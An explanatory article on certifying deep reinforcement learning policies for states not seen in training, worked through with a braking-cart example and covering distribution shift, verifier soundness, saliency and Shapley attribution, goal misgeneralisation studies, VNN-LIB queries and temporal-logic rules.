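# Certifying the behaviour of reinforcement learning policies on states not seen in training

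## Policies, states and what a certificate claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or *agent*, acts on an *environment*, such as a video game or a road with traffic. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. The *policy* π is the function that picks the action, a = π(s). Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A *run* is one sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

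Often the agent does not see the state directly but receives an *observation*, such as a camera image. Different states can produce the same observation. Murphy gives the example of a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) explains that much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it needs no well-specified model of the environment. Developers have applied it to robots, cars and medical treatment. In *deep* reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and reading its weights does not reveal how it will behave. Anyone who wants to put such a policy in charge of a machine has to establish how it will behave separately. The result is a *certificate*, which consists of a claim about the policy over a stated set of states, called its *operating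 region*, and the evidence for that claim.

Regulators are still working out what to require. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposed European rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, from November 2025, left reinforcement learning for a later extension. In June 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft guidance that covers it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The declaration matters as much as the evidence, because a policy that is faultless inside its domain can be dangerous just outside it.

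### A cart that brakes before a wall

A very small policy is enough to show this. A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 m/s. Once a second the policy decides whether to brake or coast. The cart first moves v metres; braking then lowers v by 1 (never below 0), and coasting keeps it. A crash means d below 0. The policy is a network that computes a score from one intermediate quantity, u:

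u = 2v − d + 2

score = ReLU(u) − 0.5·ReLU(u − 1) − 0.5

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The cart brakes when the score is positive. At 5 m and 2 m/s, for instance, u is 1 and the score is 0.5, so the cart brakes. The score is positive exactly when u exceeds 0.5, that is, when d < 2v + 1.5. The cart therefore brakes at distances below 3.5 m at 1 m/s, 5.5 m at 2 m/s and 7.5 m at 3 m/s.

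Every training run started at 1 or 2 m/s. Neither action raises the speed, so 3 m/s never occurred in training. Here are two runs from 11 m, one at a speed seen in training and one at 3 m/s.

| Second | Start at 2 m/s | Start at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 m, 2 m/s, coasts | 11 m, 3 m/s, coasts |
| 1 | 9 m, 2 m/s, coasts | 8 m, 3 m/s, coasts |
| 2 | 7 m, 2 m/s, coasts | 5 m, 3 m/s, brakes |
| 3 | 5 m, 2 m/s, brakes | 2 m, 2 m/s, brakes |
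| 4 | 3 m, 1 m/s, brakes | 0 m, 1 m/s, brakes |
| 5 | 2 m, stopped | −1 m, crashed |

The mistake is the decision to coast at 8 m. A cart needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s, 3 m from 2 m/s and 6 m from 3 m/s, so each extra metre per second adds more to the stopping distance than the last, but it always adds 2 m to the braking threshold. The threshold leaves enough room at the training speeds, but at 3 m/s the cart can coast from 8 m to 5 m and start braking a metre too late. Training could not have corrected this mistake because it never occurred in a training run.

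### Why training covers so little

Real state spaces are vastly larger than the cart's. Landers and Doryab put computer Go at about 10^170 states, and most robots have a continuous range of states. Training visits only a tiny part of such a space, and the states it visits are far from a random sample. Each run begins at a start state chosen by the designers, and the policy's actions then influence which states follow. As the policy improves, its runs concentrate on high-reward paths. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, observe that when a policy has only one task to master, learning to act well far from the best path is wasted effort. Skipping that learning makes training more efficient but certification harder.

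*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) shows how large the gaps can be. Liu trained eight agents separately on each of two standard control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), and divided each state space into a grid. Rules drawn from the agents' combined logs covered 608 of the 4,096 cells on Acrobot, though some of the empty cells probably match no physical position, since the coordinates include both the sine and the cosine of the same angle. Even on CartPole, which is a small problem, the rules covered 193 of the 256 cells and left about a quarter of the grid empty.

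The problem remains when a policy is learned from archived data instead of live trials. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that must learn a treatment policy from its existing records. If those records don't include a state that the best policy would visit, they contain no information about what to do there.

Unlike an image classifier, whose label for one image does not affect the next image, a policy changes the state it faces next by acting. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can therefore accumulate, so a policy that is robust at every step may still reach an unsafe state after many steps.

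The same dependence undermines the usual remedy of testing on held-out data. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a test measures how well the learner used the data it collected, but does not cover the states it never explored. A policy could therefore appear general on the test while performing well on only a tiny subset of states.

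### Three kinds of unseen state

An unseen state is one that did not occur in training. It may be close to visited states, lie in a region the agent never entered during training, or arise because the environment has changed.

Even when an unseen state is close to states seen in training, which is the most reassuring case, a policy may behave unexpectedly. Suppose the cart's training runs used only whole metres. At 2 m/s the policy brakes at 5 m and coasts at 6 m, but finding out what it does at 5.4 m requires the policy's formula. Large networks can behave far more surprisingly. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along the line segments of a board. They then filled in a single segment before the game began, which if anything brought the agent nearer to finishing. Its reward fell by an order of magnitude.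 In the network's last layer, they found that the altered boards on which the agent did worst lay far from anything in training. States that look close to a person may therefore be far apart in the network's representation. Training from one fixed starting position must have made the agent more vulnerable, since a version that began each training game with 50 random actions earned nearly twice as much on the altered boards.

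Weltevrede and colleagues give an exact test for whether training could have visited a state. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of actions from the training start states has a non-zero probability of arriving there. The cart at 3 m/s fails this test, so more exploration from the same starts would not have reached it. They write that performance in unreachable states can be arbitrarily bad, though it isn't always. In one of their experiments, an agent had to walk to the centre of a cross-shaped grid, and each starting position had its own background colour. An agent that trained mainly on the direct routes failed when the colour was new, plausibly because colour had always predicted the right move. An agent that trained on all the reachable states, where colour predicted nothing, could handle new colours. Training on more states made success more likely in that experiment, but the researchers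 acknowledge that a policy can still learn a function that fails on states it has not met.

The environment can also change under a policy that has not changed at all. Put the cart on a wet floor where only every second attempt to brake works, and the harmless run from 11 m at 2 m/s becomes 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0, −1. Murphy separates this demand, generalising across environments, from generalising across the states of one environment. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can differ between training and use:

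- the distribution of start states
- the way states produce observations, as when a sensor degrades
- the implementation of the policy, for instance at lower numerical precision or on other hardware
- the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to an action
- the reward

A new reward changes a frozen policy's score but not its behaviour, so the first four changes matter most for certification. Robustness to one change does not establish robustness to another, and none of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected tested a change in observations or implementation. Such studies cannot support a certificate of general robustness that does not name the changes it covers.

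### Four kinds of claim

People offer quite different things as evidence about a policy, and it helps to keep them apart.

An *explanation* is an account of what a decision depended on. "The cart braked because the wall was near" is a fair explanation of the decision at 5 m in both runs, but it does not show that one of them ends in a crash. Similarly, as Liu points out, pictures that highlight the influential parts of an input do not certify behaviour on unseen states.

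A *test result* records what happened in particular runs. At 3 m/s, the cart stops in time from 10 m and stops exactly at the wall from 12 m. A tester who tried only those two distances would report two passes and miss the crash from 11 m.

A *statistical bound* uses a sample of runs to limit the failure rate. If 300 independently drawn runs all end without a crash, one can say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% or more, 300 runs would all avoid a crash less than 5% of the time. The bound applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the sample, and it limits the average crash rate over those runs. If one run in a hundred starts at 3 m/s and a third of those crash, the true crash rate is 1 in 300, well within the bound, but the cart still hits the wall every time it starts from 11 m at that speed.

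A *proof over a set of states* covers every state in the set, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. At 2 m/s the cart brakes whenever d < 5.5, so it brakes at every distance from 0 to 5 m. This is by far the strongest of the four claims, but it is always conditional. For example, a proof that assumes a dry floor guarantees nothing on a wet one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists what any such guarantee depends on: a *world model* that describes how the environment behaves, a *specification* of what counts as acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise credits formal verification with a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

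The property being proved also matters. One can prove that at 3 m/s the policy brakes at every distance below 7.5 m. This is true and covers unseen states, but the cart still crashes from 11 m. The proof comes from a *single-decision check*, which examines one output of the policy over a set of inputs and ignores what happens next. Only a *closed-loop check*, which follows the policy and its environment together over many steps, can expose the crash or rule it out.

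### What a verifier's verdict means

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network obeys a *behavioural rule* on a given set of input states. The rule says what the action must or must not be in those states. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes three possible answers: the rule holds, the rule is violated, or the verifier cannot tell. The best support for "violated" is a *counterexample*, a concrete state or run that breaks the rule. The run from 11 m at 3 m/s is a counterexample to the rule that the cart never crashes, and anyone can check it by hand.

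A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false rule proved, and *complete* if it always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Usage varies between papers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to report only genuine counterexamples. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* places that requirement under completeness, so a tool that is sound by that paper's definition may report a violation where there is none.

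False alarms of this sort come from *over-approximation*. Computing the exact set of possible outcomes is often too slow, so many verifiers compute a simpler set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. Suppose a cart is between 8 and 9 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 or 3 m/s. A second later it is between 5 and 7 m away, but a faster, looser calculation might give 4 to 8 m. The looser range proves that the cart has not yet reached the wall, but it can't prove that the cart is still at least 4.5 m away, because it includes distances that the cart cannot reach. Over-approximation can therefore leave a true property unproved, but any property it does prove is true, because the larger set contains every possible outcome.

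Even a sound verdict applies only to the network as the verifier models it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the standard sound methods correctly bound the network's full-precision output. But the machine that runs the policy rounds its arithmetic, and near a threshold such as the cart's 5.5 m, a rounding error can change the action from braking to coasting. Anyone judging a certificate should therefore check whether the proof covers the deployed system's arithmetic as well as the network's weights.

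## Saliency and attribution maps

Writing a useful rule for a policy requires some idea of what the policy responds to. For the cart, the formula shows that only distance and speed matter. For a network that takes in thousands of pixels, researchers often use a *saliency map*, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much the decision depends on it. They usually draw the scores as a heat map over the image. *Attribution* is the broader term for dividing an output among the inputs, whether or not the result is a picture.

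Many agents have an *actor*, which scores the possible actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the return from the current state. A map can describe the output of either one. The two maps can look quite different for the same image, so a reader has to know which output a map explains as well as the method used to compute it.

### Gradients

The simplest method measures how fast an output f changes when one input changes by a tiny amount:

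saliency of input i = |∂f(s)/∂s_i|

The derivatives together form the *Jacobian*, so researchers also call the result Jacobian saliency. A single backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives, so the method takes little compute.

For the cart, f is the braking score and the inputs are distance and speed. When u is above 1, the score rises by half as much as u does. Since u falls by 1 for each extra metre and rises by 2 for each extra metre per second, the signed gradient is (−0.5, 1). When u is below 0, the score is flat and the gradient is (0, 0).

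| State | Action | Gradient (distance, speed) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 2 m/s | brakes | (−0.5, 1) | stops 1 m from the wall |
| 5 m, 3 m/s | brakes | (−0.5, 1) | crashes |
| 11 m, 2 m/s | coasts | (0, 0) | stops 2 m from the wall |
| 11 m, 3 m/s | coasts | (0, 0) | crashes |

The gradients are correct, but they don't help distinguish safe runs from crashes. The cart crashes because it coasts at 8 m. At that point u is exactly 0, the corner of the ReLU, where software conventionally reports a derivative of 0. The saliency map is therefore blank for this decision, even though the cart would have braked if the wall had been slightly more than half a metre closer.

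### Blurring and masking

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret on Atari video games. One reason is that following a gradient tends to produce images that the game could never show. They proposed blurring a small patch of the screen instead and measuring how much the output changes. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it and M is a soft circular mask centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

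I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The saliency of that spot for the actor is

S = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where π_u is the list of action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. For the critic, they used half the squared change in the value estimate. They repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction and filled in the rest. Blurring the ball in Pong, for instance, makes its position less certain without adding a new object. Squaring discards the direction of the change, so a bright spot does not reveal which action the ball favoured.

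Object masking works with whole objects. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe a version that finds each object by matching it against a template, covers it with the background colour, and compares the agent's estimates of the return from an action a:

saliency of object o = Q(s, a) − Q(s without o, a)

A *value-based* agent estimates a Q-value for each action and chooses the action with the highest one. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each estimate mixes the value of the state with the value of the action. For example, an enemy may lower all the estimates equally, which makes it salient even though it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

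### Shapley values

Hiding one input at a time can miss inputs that duplicate each other. If two gauges show the same speed, hiding either one may change nothing. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, address this by hiding inputs in every possible combination. Let W(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ W(C ∪ {i}) − W(C) ]

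where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. This equals the average change from revealing feature i, over all the orders in which one could reveal the features one by one. The values add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing, and a feature that never changes the output gets 0.

The meaning of the values depends on what W measures. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) worked through three choices for W in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*.

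W can be the probability of an *action*, averaged over the states that the policy visits and that match the known features. Suppose the cart visits four states equally often: 4 m or 8 m from the wall, at 1 or 2 m/s. It brakes only at 4 m and 2 m/s. With nothing known, the chance of braking is 1/4. Knowing either that the distance is 4 m or that the speed is 2 m/s raises it to 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. Each feature therefore gets ½(½ − ¼) + ½(1 − ½) = 3/8. For a decision at 3 m/s, the average for "speed known" would run over visited states with that speed, and there are none. Unless someone supplies new data, the calculation is undefined for this kind of state, which is the kind a certifier worries about.

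W can also be the critic's *prediction* of the return, but Beechey and colleagues show that the resulting Shapley values are misleading as an account of performance. In one of their small grids the best move is always north, so knowing its position cannot improve the agent's play. The vertical coordinate still has a Shapley value of −0.5 in one square, because it changes the predicted return. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws and always predicts a draw, so every square on the board gets a value of 0, including the two with the opponent's marks that force the agent to block.

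Their own proposal sets W to the return the agent earns when it acts with some features hidden. In the local version, those features are hidden only in the state under study, and the agent then continues with full information. This can separate a feature's influence on the agent's choice from its influence on the return. In their example, a driver at a junction where both turns are equally short turns left on seeing a road sign. The sign determines the action but contributes nothing to the return. In a taxi simulation, the method showed that seeing the passenger's destination before pick-up made the agent do worse, because it tended to drive towards the destination when the passenger's location was hidden.

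Suppose the cart's return is −1 if it crashes and 0 otherwise. At 5 m and 3 m/s, it crashes whether it brakes or coasts. Hiding an input doesn't change the return, so both Shapley values are 0, although the gradient is still (−0.5, 1). Both Shapley values are also 0 at 20 m and 1 m/s, where the cart is safe either way. Only the returns, −1 in the first state and 0 in the second, distinguish the crash from the safe case, and finding them requires running the cart.

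Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, later distinguished between explaining behaviour, predictions and outcomes, and criticised earlier work for confusing them. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, and explaining the return requires a separate evaluation of the policy for each combination. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops faster estimates, partly by training a model to produce the explanations instead of computing each one separately.

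### Other states and missing inputs

These methods all explain a policy's decision in one state. A gradient measures how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in that state, and blurring and masking compare the state with a few altered copies. Shapley values compare it with a collection of other states, but still explain only the decision in the original one. Even maps for a thousand states do not establish how the policy behaves in the states between them, whereas a proof over a region covers every state in it.

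*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for trusting an attribution: its scores should predict the effect of a change, and the change should be of a kind that appeared in training. Gradients can fail the first condition because they measure a network's response to tiny changes. People usually care about large changes, such as an object disappearing, and the response to those may not be proportional. The blank map at 8 m failed in this way.

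Masking often fails the second condition. It measures an input's contribution by replacing that input with something else, and the replacement may be unlike anything in training. The cart at 4 m and 2 m/s has a score of 1. Setting its distance to 0 puts it against the wall and raises the score to 3, rather than making the distance unknown. Setting its speed to 0 describes a parked cart. Similarly, a game may never produce a screen with a blurred ball or a missing enemy, and Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such an image may not be well defined.

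Using a saliency map made by masking parts of the input to draw conclusions about unseen states is partly circular, because the masked inputs are themselves unseen. Anyone who trusts the map has already assumed that the policy responds sensibly to inputs outside its training data, which is what they were trying to establish.

Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by hiding inputs during the training of an 8-billion-parameter language model, so that the model learns what a missing input looks like. A control policy would presumably need similar training before its outputs on masked inputs could be trusted as much, and even then each map would describe only one state.

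### From a map to a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the behaviour. Only three claims came with an additional experiment to check them.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. One researcher wrote that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another wrote that an agent nearing its target in a racing game "celebrates in advance". All eight claims that the survey took from Greydanus and colleagues were untested, including the suggestion that their Pong agent had overfitted to a particular opponent.

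Two of the three tested claims were checked in a useful way. In each case, a map suggested how the policy would behave in an altered state, and running the policy in that state confirmed it. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualisations that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. They added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training, and the agent kept to its route and left the pellet uneaten. They also noticed that a Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the far left, which suited the triangular formation it usually met. When they inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

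Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every such claim in a fixed form:

{set of concepts} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

A tester then changes the game itself instead of painting over pixels, so the new screen is one the game can produce. The change should preserve the concept in question. For example, moving a wall of bricks sideways leaves a tunnel through it intact. If the agent has learned the concept, the saliency should move with the tunnel.

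For the cart, one might claim that because distance and speed are salient, the policy has learned the distance it needs to stop and will therefore brake early enough at any speed. The gradient at 4 m and 2 m/s is compatible with this claim, but one run from 11 m at 3 m/s refutes it.

Atrey and colleagues tried the procedure on three hypotheses of their own, using agents trained on Breakout and Amidar.

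In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel is salient on saliency maps, which has encouraged the idea that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues slid the wall sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's saliency depended on its position, which is evidence against the agent having learned a general concept of a tunnel. Because they measured saliency and not the agent's aim, the experiment does not show how well the agent would have played with the tunnel elsewhere.

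In Amidar, the score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent may have been using it as a guide to where it should be on the board. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 at intervals, replacing it with random numbers at intervals, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward under all four, by differing amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. With object masking, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, ranging from 0.041 to 0.274. In the text, they call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but in the full results only the one for the frozen score (0.041) is insignificant. The tests probably overstate the significance anyway, because consecutive moments in a game are not independent.

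This case also shows that maps can suggest what to test. The map gave the researchers a reason to test whether the agent depended on the score, and it did. But they could not have used the maps to predict which change would reduce reward the most, because very similar maps accompanied quite different losses.

In ordinary play, the blurring method showed weak correlations, with magnitudes of about 0.2 to 0.3, between an enemy's closeness to the player and its saliency. Nearby enemies seemed brighter on the saliency maps, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot danger. But the relationship nearly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. With object masking, the correlations after such moves were between −0.063 and 0.039. The agent might still avoid enemies well, but an enemy's brightness is a poor guide to whether it does.

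These experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm, too few to estimate how often saliency claims are wrong in general. They show that a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can fail when the object it concerns is moved. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps should be used to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

### Did anyone predict behaviour on new states?

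The best argument for these methods is that they sometimes reveal a dependence that scores and ordinary observation miss. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert at three Atari games and added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. For some agents the pixels encoded the expert's move, and for the others they were random. All the agents ended up at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Saliency maps made the difference immediately clear, because they showed the agents with useful hints concentrating on those pixels. The maps also helped non-experts. Among 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, the share who picked the agent without useful hints as the more robust rose from 35.5% before seeing the maps to 58.1% afterwards. The maps suggest that removing the hints would ruin the dependent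 agents' play, but the reported experiments did not test this.

#### CoinRun and the maze

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the player runs right, past saws and enemies, to reach a coin. They attributed the agent's outputs to a hidden layer instead of to pixels, and grouped the activity there into features that seemed to detect particular objects. Then they edited the network's weights to blind the agent to a chosen hazard, and the edited agents failed more often because of that hazard. They had predicted this from their analysis, but the prediction concerned an altered network on the usual kinds of level.

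In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the hazards skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

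A saliency map from the training levels could not have shown whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. The two always appeared together, so a bright patch there would fit either goal. Even a feature that reliably detects coins would not show that the agent will go to a coin placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues had seen that training left the goal ambiguous, but they found out which goal the agents had adopted by running them. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often.

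*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) combined both approaches on another of the same group's agents, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in those channels, they could often send the mouse to a chosen square. They predicted the effect of these edits, and it held in mazes unlike those in training. But their control was only partial, and knowing that a network contains a cheese detector is not enough to predict whether the mouse will go to the cheese in a given maze.

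#### Attribution over whole runs

Recent work has begun to measure attributions over complete runs. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied a robot-arm policy that takes in two camera views, the arm's own position and a written instruction. They divided one successful run of each task into phases at the points where the arm's movements changed markedly. Each pair of a phase and an input became a player in a Shapley calculation, with W(C) as the probability that the robot completes the task when only the pairs in C are intact. They replaced the inputs in the other pairs with an average image, an average arm position or an empty instruction. After each substitution, they ran the simulation to the end, so an early error could affect everything that followed.

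On 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once during the run. Kim and Park checked their rankings by replacing the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measuring the loss of success. Their method scored 0.810, compared with 0.670 for a ranking based on immediate changes in the action and 0.278 for a random ranking. Removing one block at a time and rerunning the task scored 0.780, which is not clearly worse than their method, so most of the gain came from measuring success instead of the next action.

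The rankings predicted which missing inputs would make the robot fail, and the tests confirmed those predictions. However, every run of a task began from the same initial state and used phases taken from a single successful run. A different initial state could change both the phases and the ranking. The tests therefore support conclusions about losing a camera during a familiar task, but not about unfamiliar tasks.

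#### Transfer from simulation

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to shape training. The policy learns to drive a small robot car in simulation and then has to drive a real one. A previously trained "teacher" policy supplies a map of the pixels that matter to its steering. While the new policy trains, the method changes colours, textures and lighting most strongly where the teacher's map gives pixels little weight. It also penalises the new policy for relying on those areas.

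On one simulated track that was not used for training, the new policy drove 18% farther than the teacher and about 2.7 times as far as a policy trained without any such variation. On another, it strayed more than twice as far from the centre of the lane as the plain policy. Yao and colleagues also report longer drives on real tracks, and maps that stayed more consistent between simulation and reality. The driving tests are good evidence about the policy. Yao and colleagues compared the maps after the transfer, so the comparison helps to explain the result but did not predict it. One risk of the design is that if the teacher relies on something irrelevant, the method will protect that and train the new policy to rely on it too.

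#### Attention during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) come closest to forecasting behaviour in changed environments, in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of images and track the totals during training. By "attention" they mean an object's share of the saliency. On Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN had about 60% of their attention on the bricks late in training, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO.

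The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring the score and the wall above the bricks, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any agent. Three other saliency methods showed the same heavy reliance on bricks, so the finding did not depend on a single method.

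The maps match behaviour on unfamiliar screens impressively well, but the comparison covers only two families of algorithm. Unlike A2C and PPO, DQN and QR-DQN learn action values from a store of past experience, so another difference between the families could explain both the attention and the fragility. Beylier and colleagues list predicting robustness as a future use of the method.

They found a similar match in a version of Pong with two balls. In controlled trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually played the one it attended to more, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents trained with a second ball that earned no reward still attended to it somewhat, and sometimes chased it.

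The third experiment by Beylier and colleagues suggests how a map can lead to a better test. Agents controlling a simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and they relied more on the sense of the arm's position than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved. The new agents attended more to the buttons, which supports the suspicion, but they had also been trained differently. Finding out what the original agents do when the buttons move would require testing them in that setting.

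## Writing the required behaviour as a checkable rule

Engineers need a requirement to judge whether a policy's behaviour is acceptable. They usually start with a sentence such as "the cart must brake when it is close to the wall and moving fast". A verifier cannot use that sentence until someone has put numbers on "close" and "fast" and defined "brake" in terms of the network's output. One possible rule is that the cart must brake when it is 1 to 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 to 3 m/s.

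The *precondition* of a rule is the set of inputs it covers, and the *postcondition* is what must be true of the output for all of them:

1 ≤ d ≤ 3 and 2 ≤ v ≤ 3 ⇒ score > 0

A verifier checks a rule by searching for an input that breaks it. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes a query as a network N, an input property P and an output property Q. The verifier must determine whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). Q is normally the opposite of the desired behaviour, so for the cart it is "score ≤ 0". Any input that satisfies both properties is then a counterexample, and the rule holds if there are none.

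The cart is simple enough to check by hand. In every state that satisfies the precondition, u lies between 3 and 7. The score is u/2 when u is above 1, so it never falls below 1.5 in these states. The rule therefore holds even at 3 m/s, a speed that never occurred in training.

The rule to be checked comes from a requirement, so a policy can break it. Rules inferred from a policy's logged decisions only describe what the policy already does. The written principles that developers give language models are usually too vague for a verifier to check.

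### The VNN-LIB format

Most verifiers accept queries in a common format called VNN-LIB. In version 2.0, the cart query looks like this, apart from an opening line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network cart
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 3.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 2.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 3.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
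```

X[0] is the distance, X[1] the speed and Y[0] the score. The network is in a separate file. The last line describes the failure, so the desired answer is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no input meets all five conditions. Otherwise the solver returns an input that meets them all. This query also covers speeds that the cart never has, such as 2.5 m/s. Including these speeds is harmless here, but in another query it could produce a counterexample that cannot occur.

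*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain why the old version was a weak basis for a certificate. The old version had no formal grammar, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. Users also could not specify which kind of number they meant, such as the rounded numbers the deployed system uses. In the new version, "float32" in the cart query specifies 32-bit rounded numbers.

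Realistic solver queries can be very long and hard to read. The specification language Vehicle lets the engineer write a readable rule instead. It generates the queries from that rule and translates the solver's answers back.

### Rules for whole runs

"The cart never crashes" is a requirement about a sequence of states. Engineers often write such requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the main operators of linear temporal logic (LTL):

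| Operator | Meaning | Cart example |
|---|---|---|
| □p | p is true now and at every later step | □(d ≥ 0): the cart never crashes |
| ♢p | p is true now or at some later step | ♢(v = 0): the cart eventually stops |
| ○p | p is true at the next step | ○(v ≤ 2): the speed is at most 2 m/s a second from now |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen | (d ≥ 0) U (v = 0 and d ≥ 0): the cart stops without having crashed |

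The operators can also be nested. In an example by Manganaris and colleagues, a robot patrols an office building, and □♢(office 1) means that it must keep returning to office 1 forever.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and a margin, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. For □(d ≥ 0), the margin is the smallest distance d reached during the run. It is 2 m for the cart that starts from 11 m at 2 m/s, and −1 m for the one that starts at 3 m/s.

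Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL to check both *safety* rules, which forbid something bad, and *liveness* rules, which require something good to happen eventually. Among the systems they checked was Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. One safety rule required Aurora to lower its sending rate when delays are close to their minimum but at most half the packets arrive. whiRL found an input for which Aurora kept the rate unchanged. A weaker liveness rule required only that Aurora not maintain or raise its rate forever under such losses. whiRL found no violation in runs of up to 8 steps and ran out of time on longer ones. Another liveness rule required Aurora to eventually raise its rate under excellent conditions, but whiRL found a two-step loop in which Aurora kept lowering its rate.

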